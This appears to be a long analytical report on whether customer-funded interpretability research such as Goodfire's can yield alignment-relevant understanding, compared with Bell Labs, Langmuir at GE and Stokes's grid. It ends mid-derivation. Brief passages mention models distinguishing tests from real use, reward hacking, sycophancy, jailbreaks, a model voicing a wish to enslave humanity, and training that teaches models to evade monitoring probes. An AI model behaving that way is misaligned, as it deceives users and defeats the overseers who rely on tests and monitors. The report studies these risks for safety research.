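# Which ways of organizing research produced deep understanding alongside usable tools, and what they imply for AI safety research funded by customers

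## What is being asked, and what counts as understanding and as a tool

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI developers, governments and philanthropists have funded much of it, and a few startups now hope to fund it by selling working products to customers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a funding announcement from February 2026, sets out one such plan, which combines paying customers, basic research and safer AI. The startups hope that the work customers buy will also yield the explanations of AI models that safety needs. Critics expect customer demands to crowd those explanations out. The question is whether research that customers pay for can explain AI models well enough to align them. The startups are young, so much of the evidence must come from older laboratories that tried to do useful work and fundamental science together.

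### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Some definitions are less demanding. The one in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, requires only behavior that users and deployers "are willing to stand behind", and the survey still lists alignment as an unsolved problem. It describes several kinds of failure. Models state falsehoods with confidence and agree with whatever a user asserts (sycophancy). Users can bypass models' safety training with carefully built prompts (jailbreaks). In training, models find ways to collect a reward without doing what the reward was for. Aligning more capable systems is harder still, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

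Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. Developers make a language model by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question, and the numbers come without labels. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that success would explain present safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of "powerful future models that have not yet been built".

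Researchers disagree about how close anyone has come to understanding AI models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, argued in a 26,000-word post that models may be easier to read than his field had believed. One of his examples was a neuron (a single unit of a network) in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron seems to respond to two unrelated things, cars and cats, but Cammarata noticed that they share a V shape. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. There is no agreed unit for measuring such a share, so Hilton's figure is better read as his judgment.

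### Why tools may not be enough

People use many things they cannot explain. This is usually fine because they can see a failure and repair or replace what failed. Alignment is different because a failure may not be visible in time to do this.

Developers check a safety method mainly by testing the model they applied it to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that such testing has become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers then apply the same method to a stronger model. The same report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls it "unclear" whether current safeguards will work on more capable systems. Many good results on older models do not settle this. An explanation of why the method works would help, because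 developers could use it to work out the conditions under which the method will fail.

Refusals are a good example. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models mostly do. Researchers argued in 2025 that this training changes only the first few tokens of a reply (a token is a word or a piece of one) and leaves the harmful knowledge intact. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, calls this shallow safety alignment. If the researchers are right, their account both explains the refusals and identifies a weakness that a refusal rate, however high, would not have revealed. Once a model gets past its opening words without refusing, the rest of its reply should be much the same as if it had never had safety training.

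This establishes that understanding would be valuable, but not that anyone can get it in time or that good tools could never suffice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less ambitious about understanding models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move over the previous year from reverse-engineering models to "directly" solving problems and checking progress by experiment. If developers could test every new model honestly and thoroughly before it could do damage, tools might well be enough, but understanding becomes more necessary the less one trusts those tests.

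### Bush's sequence

Long before AI, people argued over whether the same laboratory should pursue both explanation and usefulness. They usually distinguish basic research, done to explain something whatever its use, from applied research, done to solve a particular practical problem.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American science during the Second World War, gave the classic argument for putting basic research first. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the president, Bush (1945) wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". It yields general knowledge that bears on many practical problems but doesn't completely answer any of them. Applied research supplies the complete answers. But new products rest on new principles, so applied researchers always depend on a stock of basic knowledge that others must supply, which Bush called "scientific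 capital". He also argued that some fraction of basic investigations will certainly prove useful but nobody can predict which ones, so it makes little sense to choose among them by promised use.

Bush feared that the country was applying scientific knowledge faster than it was adding to it. By Bush's figures, industry and government raised their research spending, nearly all of it applied, from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940. Spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by the endowed research institutes fell. He wanted public money to make up the difference, and the scientists who received it to be free of demands for quick results.

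Later writers call the sequence from basic research to applied research, development and production the linear model. As history, it has obvious gaps. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the basic/applied distinction, points out that James Watt built his steam engine before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics, and that the science owes a good deal to the engine. A country can also prosper without its own basic research. Bush himself granted that nineteenth-century American industry had relied largely on European discoveries, and Japan later did much the same with other countries' science. The political scientist Donald Stokes makes this objection in *Completing the Bush Model* and suspects that the theory succeeded partly because it was convenient. Scientists after the war wanted federal money without federal control, and the theory implied that control would be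 self-defeating.

### Stokes's grid

The linear model is associated with the view that basic and applied research lie at opposite ends of a line, so that moving toward one means moving away from the other. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) challenged this view with the case of Louis Pasteur, whose work belongs at both ends. Stokes replaced the line with two separate yes-or-no questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it.

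| | Use does not inspire the work | Use inspires the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted a model of the atom's structure and had no immediate application in mind. Edison wanted to sell electric light, and at his Menlo Park laboratory he allowed no time for asking what a result meant. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd effect, wrote it in his notebook and went on with the lamp. Stokes, borrowing the point from Nathan Rosenberg, remarks that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

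*Pasteur's quadrant*, from The Roots of Progress, recounts how Pasteur worked for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar who wanted better processes. In doing so, he showed the part that microbes play in fermentation and discovered that some organisms live without oxygen. This is use-inspired basic research, which seeks a general explanation because solving a practical problem requires one. The startups that sell interpretability would like to do this kind of research.

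Stokes thought that research could move between the cells of the grid in any order. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, shows that Stokes did not intend the grid as a ranking with Pasteur at the top, although readers often take it for one. Other people added the arrows that point to the upper right corner. Even the unnamed cell included some research, such as the patient recording of species behind Peterson's field guide to North American birds.

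A more serious problem is that the grid sorts research by motive. Issues in Science and Technology objects that a researcher's motives at the time are only a small part of what matters, and that a classification based on them leaves out institutions and the decades over which results prove useful. Motives are also easy to claim. Klahr quotes one scholar who placed an entire discipline in Pasteur's quadrant, and any company could claim the same place for its research in a mission statement.

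The Roots of Progress makes a different objection, that even Pasteur did not pursue discovery and invention at the same time. He worked on one or the other and was unusually quick to switch. His fermentation work started as an industrial job and turned into biology, while his first engineered vaccine came out of a scientific study of livestock disease and a botched experiment. If combined research works this way, a laboratory needs permission to change goals partway through, but a customer waiting for a product would see a turn to theory as a delay.

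So the grid does not show where such work survives. It might do best in a firm that sells to many customers, in a laboratory inside one large company, under a government agency with a public mission, or in an institute that keeps its distance from all three.

### The test

Motives are easy to profess, so it is safer to judge a laboratory by what it produced. In this report, understanding means an explanation of why something happens that correctly predicts cases it was not built on and that people outside the laboratory can reuse. A tool is something that someone other than its makers uses to get something done.

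Philosophers of the field have proposed somewhat different criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires an explanation to answer a why-question and to compress many observations by finding the regularity in them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which deals with attempts to recover a model's inner mechanisms, adds that the explanation must be causal and open to refutation. These are sensible requirements, but an explanation fitted to old observations can be short, causal and still wrong, which new cases would reveal. Alignment has to deal with new cases, since every more capable model is one. The condition about outsiders is there because nobody else can check or build on an explanation that a company keeps to itself. It is a little too strict, since some secret knowledge is surely correct.

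Cammarata's neuron shows how the test works. If the V shape is the explanation, the neuron should respond to V shapes in pictures without cars or cats, and it should stop responding when a cat's pose hides the shape. If both predictions hold, that counts as understanding, though only of one neuron in an old model. The larger claim, that modern language models can be understood in the same way, requires the same success on models and neurons that Cammarata did not pick.

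A sale is weak evidence that something is a usable tool, because customers buy plenty of things they later abandon. Regular use by people with a job to do is better evidence. Work can also pass either the test for tools or the test for understanding without passing the other. Watt's engine was a useful tool long before people understood heat, and Bohr's model of the atom provided understanding before anyone had a use for it.

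### Drift, and four questions to ask

The critics worry about drift, the gradual move of a research group from the questions it was founded to answer to work that pays sooner. Bush expected something like it. On Stokes's reading, he believed in a kind of Gresham's law of research, in which applied work drives out pure work wherever the two mix. Drift can happen without bad intent or a decision to abandon the founding question. Each contract is reasonable when it arrives, but after five years nobody is working on that question.

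A change of direction is not enough to prove drift. The Google DeepMind team may have dropped full reverse-engineering because the evidence had turned against it, which is what good researchers should do. To tell the cases apart one has to know who had a hold on the work, and four questions bring that out for any organization:

- Who picks the problem?
- Who pays?
- How long does the money last?
- Who decides what the group publishes?

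Bush had an answer to each. The universities and institutes that did the research would control its method and scope. The public would pay for it through a new agency with funding stable enough for long programs. A board would release most of the science kept secret during the war, once it could no longer help the enemy.

Current arrangements are messier. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that will examine its models from within the company. One is Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the desks. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Another is Goodfire. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's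 own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's independence is most limited in publication. It has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. Results on OpenAI's unreleased models go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public.

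## The case for safety research paid for by customers

People who start safety companies accept that customers will influence their research and think this is mostly an advantage. A customer who pays for a technique soon finds out whether it works, whereas a group funded by grants can continue for years without anyone using its results, as long as it persuades its funders. Revenue and investment can also support more researchers than grants do, and real deployments expose problems that laboratory researchers would not have thought of. Critics warn that profit will pull such companies away from safety, but Goodfire's founders bet that it would not.

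### A company founded for safety

Two of them, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, reports that they left in 2023 because they thought AI risk was the most critical problem to work on. Balsam had built AI into RippleMatch's products and found it hard to engineer with a system when he couldn't see how it worked. He suggested to Ho that startups were an unexplored way to expand AI research. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that "for-profit organizations could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit".

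The third founder, Tom McGrath, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire's announcement of its first funding. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* dates the company to June 2024 and lists it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

Investors put $7 million into Goodfire in August 2024 and another $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. The company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the April round. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

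Goodfire has two lines of business. The first, which it calls intentional design, is to find out why a customer's model behaves as it does, change the behavior, and monitor the model in use. The second is scientific discovery. Some laboratories have models, trained on genomes or medical data, that beat human experts at narrow tasks, and they want to know what the models have learned. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, among its partners. It also continues to invest in its own foundational research, because it says interpretability "would not exist" without basic research.

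Balsam, now the chief technology officer, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) that contracts cost at least a million dollars and that customers come from the life sciences, finance, government and other industries. Goodfire's research engineers work alongside the customer's staff. Later in 2026 the company began selling Silico, a set of AI agents that run interpretability experiments, for $1,000 a month. Silico started as an internal tool. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Balsam said that the large contracts would continue alongside it.

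Ho argues that customers will pay for an explanation, and not just for better test results, because testing often fails to show what went wrong. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), he recalls the ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users extremely. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but they had no tools to find the cause inside the model. Companies that adapt a model to their own needs run the same risk on a smaller scale. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, which accompanies an interview with Ho, describes a model that expressed a wish to "enslave humanity" after researchers trained it on insecure code. If ordinary customers keep encountering side effects like these, some of them will want to know what their training changed. Their commercial interest then overlaps with the interest of alignment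 researchers, at least for the failures that customers notice.

### From a contract to research and back

The plan depends on paid work and research improving each other. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, described how this works in another podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). McGrath and others ask customers what is going wrong with their models. Goodfire's staff apply the best current methods to those problems and look for where the methods fail. Those failures become research questions. When the researchers find a better method, it can go into the platform that Goodfire uses for its own experiments and for customers, and the company can then take on contracts it could not have fulfilled before. Deng summarized the plan as "look at real world problems, try to translate that into a research agenda", while making progress on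 both at once.

Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, illustrates what a customer contributes. Rakuten wanted to avoid passing its users' personal information to outside companies when its AI agents handled their queries. Goodfire built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and picks out the private details. Mark Bissell, a member of Goodfire's technical staff, described the complications in the same interview. Goodfire could not train the monitor on real customer data, so it used synthetic data and hoped the monitor would also work on real data. The monitor had to handle Japanese as well as English, and the way the model splits Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs. It also had to find the exact tokens to remove, whereas a research team might have settled for flagging whole sentences.

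Edison would have fixed most of these problems without studying them further. The shortage of real training data is more interesting because alignment researchers face it too. Nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a very capable model deceived its developers, so anyone who wants to detect deception has to train the detector on staged cases and hope that it works on real ones. At Rakuten, Goodfire could measure how well a monitor trained on synthetic data performed on real data. An ordinary privacy contract therefore produced evidence on a question that matters for alignment, though deception is surely harder to detect than an address.

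Practical work has also changed Goodfire's view of its own tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a longer list of mostly inactive features. They hope that each feature will correspond to one readable concept. Goodfire tried to use these features to detect hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. It trained probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one property, and compared probes that read the features with probes that read the raw activity. Deng reports that in many cases the raw activity worked better. This was surprising, because the features were supposed to be the cleaner version. (Rakuten was an exception, which Deng attributes largely to its noisier data.)

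Steering, which Goodfire offered in its first product, also fell short. It pushes a model's internal activity toward a chosen concept while the model runs, but the company found that it still worked less well than rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. Goodfire then assigned researchers to develop successors to sparse autoencoders and more powerful forms of steering.

A laboratory without customers could have made both comparisons, since rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. But researchers who have spent years on steering can usually find a task on which it does well and publish that. A customer has no attachment to steering and will use the prompt. This is what Balsam means when he says that dealing with the market is how you "see if your techniques really work". It is a good argument about tools but a weaker one about understanding, because a customer can reveal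 that a method failed without revealing why, and may be content with a patch. All these stories also come from Goodfire's own staff, who have an interest in telling them well.

In an interview that Latent Space recorded at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025, Goodfire's researchers cited Pasteur's quadrant to describe this way of working. According to Summify's *State of MechInterp*, an automated summary of the recording, they argued for alternating between open-ended study and applications, much as The Roots of Progress describes Pasteur doing. A laboratory that works this way needs someone to pay for the months it spends on theory. Goodfire is supposed to provide for those months through its separate foundational research.

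The scientific contracts also make it easier to check claims about what a pattern inside a model represents. Such claims are hard to check in a language model, but Ho points out that scientific models mostly learn from data about the physical world, so researchers can compare what they find in the model with what scientists already know. Goodfire, for instance, recovered species' positions on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model. If a method finds known biology where it should be, there is some reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer. But this doesn't show that the method would work on a model that behaves differently when tested, which we wouldn't expect a genome model to do.

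Goodfire did not plan this business. Deng recalls that healthcare institutions got in touch after hearing a podcast, when the company was about three months old and nobody there had used such models. Supporters of customer funding can fairly claim this as a success, because a grant proposal written that summer would probably not have mentioned genomes.

### More researchers, and a different kind of persuasion

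Interpretability is still a small field. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on it full time. By February 2026 the startup Goodfire alone had more than 40 employees, though some were engineers or had other jobs. If Ho's guess was roughly right, Goodfire had noticeably enlarged the field in under two years.

Supporters of for-profit safety work expect this to be repeatable, because venture investors have far more money than the philanthropists who fund AI safety. They also think that relying on many possible investors is safer than relying on a few grantmakers. The FTX Future Fund was a major source of grants until it collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and its grantees had to look for other funding at short notice. A company that loses one investor can approach another if its business looks sound. Unlike a nonprofit, a company can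 also offer shares to early employees.

They criticize grants for their weak feedback as well as their size. Grantmakers can seldom test a research result directly, so they have to rely on proposals and the opinions of other researchers, who may share the same assumptions. An agenda that appeals to this small group can continue for years without anyone discovering that it leads nowhere. Academic researchers face a similar problem because they need to publish at prestigious conferences. By contrast, a company with nothing that people want to buy runs out of money, and everyone can see that it failed.

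But a startup can also survive for quite a long time by persuading investors. Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds over about eighteen months, while Balsam says of Silico, "We're not currently making significant money at this price". So investors who believe in Goodfire have probably paid for most of its work so far, much as grantmakers pay for a nonprofit's. Unlike grantmakers, investors will eventually want to see revenue, but so far the market has tested Goodfire's techniques more than its business.

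Sales may also spread safety methods to people who would never read a safety paper. An executive who gives no thought to superintelligence can still buy a monitor to keep private data from leaking. Once such products are on the market, a government can require companies to use them, which is much harder when the only version is a researcher's code.

Other safety organizations have also turned to products. The nonprofit Transluce offers Docent, a product for analyzing the behavior of AI agents, alongside its research. This suggests that an organization can get feedback from users without taking on investors. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, set it up as a safety company, and it now sells some of the world's most capable models. According to Balsam, Anthropic uses probes to decide when to switch a user from a stronger model to a weaker one. He says nearly every leading AI company now has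 such guardrails, with the possible exception of OpenAI. If he is right, companies already use a method from interpretability research every day, on a scale that no grant could have funded.

### A reason to protect the monitors

Goodfire's most disputed idea is to use interpretability to train models as well as to inspect them. For example, if a probe can detect when a model is making something up, developers can run it as a monitor, but they can also penalize the model in training whenever the probe goes off. The penalty may make the model more truthful, or it may teach the model to make things up in ways the probe misses. In the second case, developers would have the same problem without a working monitor to detect it. Mowshowitz calls training against a monitor "the most forbidden technique".

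Goodfire replies that in its work on hallucinations it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which makes the probe harder to evade. It also says it has a commercial reason to avoid training methods that make models unreadable, because it sells probes as monitors. Balsam said, "If we destroyed monitorability, we would destroy one of our value propositions". A company that sold only training would not have this reason to be careful.

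The argument for safety research paid for by customers is clever and, I think, partly successful, but it would need a customer who can tell when a monitor has stopped working.

Rakuten can look for leaked addresses, but no customer can check whether a monitor for deception still works, and that kind of monitor matters most for alignment. Goodfire also would not lose a sale if another developer copied Goodfire's training method and made its own monitors unreliable.

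Balsam and McGrath are more cautious than the commercial argument requires. McGrath would not use these methods on a frontier model given the current state of the science, and he would first want serious tests showing that auditors could still find hidden problems afterward. For now, Balsam advises against using them to make models less deceptive. He prefers to start with problems such as hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the results carefully, and hopes to work up to the cases that matter more.

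### Who controls the work at Goodfire

Goodfire and its customers choose the problems together. The customer brings a model and a complaint about it, but Goodfire is selective about its partners, and its researchers decide which general question to draw from the complaint. The researchers also choose the foundational research. This gives them more freedom than an ordinary contractor, as long as the company can afford to turn customers away.

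Both investors and customers fund Goodfire, and the investors include Anthropic, whose models might one day have to be evaluated with Goodfire's methods. It is hard to tell how long the money will last. If 40 employees cost a million dollars each per year, including computing, the $150 million would last a little under four years without revenue, or less if the staff grew. A buyer could also change all these arrangements at once. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire.

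Goodfire decides what to publish. In the interview after the February funding round, McGrath said the company was holding back some of its work on intentional design, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. He argued that if the last step of a project turned out to be dangerous, a company that had already published every earlier step could not take them back. He admitted to being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist". Later in the year, Balsam said Goodfire had published nearly all of its research. Both statements may be true, but the small part a company withholds could well be the part that competitors and other safety researchers most want.

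Balsam has also said that Goodfire would not keep a solution to alignment to itself for profit. Its status as a public benefit corporation allows the directors to keep that promise at the shareholders' expense but does not require them to.

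## The case for a laboratory inside one company: General Electric and Bell Labs

Some of the most productive industrial laboratories of the twentieth century worked for a customer that owned them and so could not easily leave, whereas Goodfire's customers can leave when a contract ends. The best known is Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Three of its managers explained its success in much the same way. They thought research does best when one organization depends on it and supplies its problems, but leaves researchers free to choose how to approach them. The three were Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951; James Fisk, who succeeded Kelly as president; and John Pierce, an engineer who spent thirty-five years there.

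Pierce thought the staff did so well mainly because other people needed their work. Gilliam quotes him in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*: "Someone depended on them for something, and was anxious to get it." Fisk saw "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". By his rough estimate, a hundred or so of every thousand scientific problems are interesting, and one or two will benefit both science and the company. He thought the manager's job was to create conditions in which researchers would find those one or two themselves. Kelly, quoted in Pierce's *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975), held that industrial researchers must be as good as those in universities and have equivalent freedom.

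Pierce had also seen laboratories that nobody depended on. In the 1960s he visited many government laboratories for a presidential advisory committee. In *John R. Pierce* (1982), an oral history recorded in 1979, he said that their people were good enough to do important things, but many weren't doing them because no one had made the laboratory responsible for progress in any area. Some laboratories had become "job-shops" that took a little money for this and a little for that. A startup with many customers could end up in the same position, because each customer needs its own problem solved and none needs the startup to understand AI models in general.

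### Langmuir's light bulbs

General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900, a quarter of a century before Bell Labs opened, when European chemists were inventing lamps that outperformed the company's carbon-filament bulb. By 1909 William Coolidge was trying to make filaments there from tungsten, which can get much hotter than carbon but crumbles easily. That July Irving Langmuir, a chemistry teacher from New Jersey, arrived for a summer job. Willis Whitney, the director, gave him no project and told him to look around. Suits and Martin, in *Irving Langmuir*, report that he did so for two days and then chose to work on tungsten wires.

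Langmuir's choice had a good deal to do with the equipment. The lamp factory produced a much better vacuum than he had used at his university, and the new wires could reach very high temperatures. A light bulb was therefore an excellent vessel for studying how gases behave near hot metal, the subject of his doctoral thesis. Interpretability researchers inside an AI developer have a similar advantage, since they can study models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

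Langmuir first suspected that gases trapped in the tungsten made it brittle. He heated a wire in a vacuum to drive them out and collected about 7,000 times the wire's volume of gas, far more than it could have held. According to Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Found The Universe In A Light Bulb*, he traced the gas to water vapor, which came off the glass walls and broke apart on the hot filament. This discovery did not fix the brittleness, which Coolidge solved separately. General Electric began selling improved tungsten bulbs in 1911.

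The new bulbs turned black inside after a few hundred hours. Most specialists blamed traces of gas left in the bulb and wanted a better vacuum. Langmuir (1913), in *Tungsten Lamps of High Efficiency-I*, identified the gases, which included water vapor, carbon dioxide, hydrogen and nitrogen, and showed by experiment that all except water vapor made little difference. The tungsten was evaporating and settling on the glass, so even a perfect vacuum would not have prevented the blackening.

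Langmuir therefore did the opposite of what the specialists advised and filled the bulb with nitrogen, and later argon. Many of the tungsten atoms that left the filament now hit gas molecules and bounced back, but the gas also carried heat away, which wasted electricity. Langmuir knew from his earlier measurements that a thin wire in gas loses nearly as much heat and metal as a thick one, although it has less surface to shine from and less metal to spare. Thick filaments would have worked well, but most lamps needed thin ones, so he wound the thin wire into a tight coil, which loses heat much as a single thick wire would. His gas-filled lamp with a coiled filament remained the standard incandescent bulb.

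The same experiments led him to surface chemistry. When Langmuir heated a filament in hydrogen, the heat loss rose suddenly at high temperatures, and he concluded that the hydrogen molecules were splitting into atoms. Some of these atoms stuck to the inside of the glass in a layer one atom thick, according to the Nobel Prize's *Irving Langmuir*. Langmuir proposed that each gas molecule that strikes a solid sticks to it for a time, almost as if by a chemical bond, and then evaporates. The surface can hold only one layer because the bond reaches no further. Chemists had previously assumed that the gas forms a thick layer that thins out with distance.

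This picture gives a formula. Let θ be the fraction of the surface that the gas covers and p the gas pressure. Molecules land on the bare part at a rate proportional to p(1 − θ) and leave the covered part at a rate proportional to θ. When arrivals and departures balance,

θ = Kp / (1 + Kp),

where K measures how readily the molecules stick compared with how readily they leave, and depends on the materials and the temperature. If Kp is 1, the gas covers half the surface. If Kp is 9, it covers 90%, and raising the pressure further achieves little because the layer is nearly full.

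Langmuir extended his ideas about surface layers to oil films on water, where he could work out the length of a molecule from the thickness of the film. He also used them to explain how a metal surface speeds up a chemical reaction, which takes place within the layer. He won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* compares the surface to a chessboard on which the particles have fixed places. It cites experiments with electron beams in which hydrogen on a nickel crystal formed a regular pattern, with its atoms twice as far apart as the nickel atoms. These experiments were a good test of his ideas because their method did not come from research on light bulbs.

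The theory also improved General Electric's products. Some filaments that contained a little thorium gave off far more electrons than others, and nobody knew why. In 1923 Langmuir showed that the best of them had a layer of thorium one atom thick on the surface. These filaments emitted up to 100,000 times as many electrons as pure tungsten, which made them useful in radio tubes.

Accounts differ about what Langmuir was trying to do. The American Physical Society's profile *Irving Langmuir* describes the blackening as his first project. Langmuir said that he saw no use for his early experiments, "nor did I even have any applications in mind". General Electric liked to present him as a disinterested scientist, which suited its publicity and its patent disputes. But his notebooks from his first full year show that he took suggestions from the company's production side. So his place on Stokes's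 grid depends on which account one believes. Either way, the company had a problem that mattered to it, and Whitney let Langmuir continue after Langmuir found that the problem was not what people had thought.

### How Bell Labs chose its problems

Bell Labs opened in 1925 and at first had no policy of free research. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes how Clinton Davisson, a physicist there, began studying electrons because of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. He had to persuade his managers to let him pursue a more puzzling result. In 1927 he showed that electrons can behave as waves, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1937. The methods that made Bell Labs famous developed mostly under Kelly and his successors.

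Kelly organized the work into three areas. The first covered research and what he called fundamental development, and it had no schedule because nobody could predict when a really new idea would work. The second was systems engineering, whose staff decided which new systems were worth developing and what they had to achieve. The third was the development of specific products, which had a strict schedule.

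Researchers could study anything that someone believed was relevant to communication in a broad sense. This included superconductivity and a good deal of pure mathematics, but Pierce gave genetics as an example of a subject outside the limits. Gilliam calls this arrangement a long leash and a narrow fence, and Pierce quotes David Slepian, a mathematician at Bell Labs, making a similar point: "Research should be random in the small, but not in the large." In practice, the limits depended on the quality of the work. Pierce observed that ordinary work had to be useful soon, but inspired work did not.

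Bell Labs could give a beginner too much freedom. When Pierce arrived in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He eventually learned from conversations that people needed better tubes for amplifiers, and worked on those. Gilliam is generous in presenting this as the system working exactly as it should, since Pierce also remembered that the people working nearest to him were rather secretive and said, "Heaven knows how I found anything useful to do." Pierce guessed that for every researcher who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

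Much of that help came from requests. Gilliam reports that Bell Labs had one firm rule, that researchers could not refuse to help a colleague who asked, whether the colleague worked in research or on applications. Helping took time from the researchers' own projects but also showed them where existing knowledge ran out. Unlike a customer contract, the rule did not commit researchers to months of work for the engineer who asked, so they could return to the general question afterward.

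Bell Labs supplemented such meetings with a systems engineering group. Kelly assigned about 10% of the scientific and technical staff to it, choosing people who knew research, development and the daily running of the telephone network. They tracked which parts wore out, what repairs cost and where one technical problem was holding up a whole service. They took these problems to researchers and brought new findings back to the engineers who could use them.

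This was a large investment compared with the research itself. Gilliam puts basic researchers at 7% to 18% of Bell Labs staff, depending on the year and on which manager gave the estimate. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, puts the formal research department at about 6%, though other departments also did some research. At times Bell Labs may have had as many people looking for the right problems as it had basic researchers.

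Choosing the right problem could save the company a great deal of money. One executive liked to point out that Bell chemists had invented a plastic covering for telephone cables that saved more than the entire research budget for that decade. Researchers would not have found this problem in physics journals, because it showed up in the cost of maintaining cables. AT&T owned its cables for decades and paid for every repair, so it had good reason to find out why they failed. A manufacturer that only sold cable might have had less reason to investigate.

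Systems engineers also decided when a project was not ready. Before Bell Labs began work on the Nike antiaircraft missile, the engineers studied the project and found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. Development started only after researchers had filled that gap. Kelly knew of other military projects that had mixed research with development to save time, and he thought they had lost time as a result.

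But choosing better problems does not always produce deeper science. Systems engineers looked for the most valuable problem, and often that was an engineering problem. In 1966 the systems engineers Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took up a 1947 proposal for a mobile telephone system that divided a region into a honeycomb of small cells, so that distant cells could share frequencies. Joel Engel joined them about a year later. They worked out how large the cells should be, how to split them as the number of users grew, and how to pass a moving caller from one cell to the next. This planning was essential to the cellular network, but Gilliam notes that the project needed no great new scientific discovery.

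### The noise in a resistor

Noise did call for new physics. A telephone signal weakens as it travels, so a long line needs amplifiers, which strengthen any noise at their input along with the speech. In the 1920s J. B. Johnson, a physicist at Bell Labs, studied the faint hiss that remained in very sensitive amplifiers. Some of it came from the vacuum tubes, and the rest depended on the resistor (a component that limits current) across the amplifier's input.

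Johnson connected carbon filaments, metal wire, salt solutions and other conductors to an amplifier and measured the noise from each. The average squared noise voltage rose in proportion to the conductor's resistance and absolute temperature, regardless of its material.

Harry Nyquist, an engineer at AT&T, explained why. Heat keeps the charges in any conductor in random motion. At a given instant slightly more of them may be at one end than at the other, which produces a small voltage even when nobody has connected a battery. Nyquist derived its size:

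V² = 4kTRΔf

V² is the average of the squared noise voltage, and its square root, V, is the usual measure of the noise in volts. T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), R is the resistance in ohms, and Δf is the width in hertz of the frequency band that the amplifier lets through. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and converts a temperature into an average energy of random motion.

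In a short derivation, Nyquist imagined two equal resistors at the same temperature, one at each end of a long line that loses no energy and reflects none at its ends. Each resistor sends noise power to the other. The two flows must be equal, or one resistor would heat up while the other cooled, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

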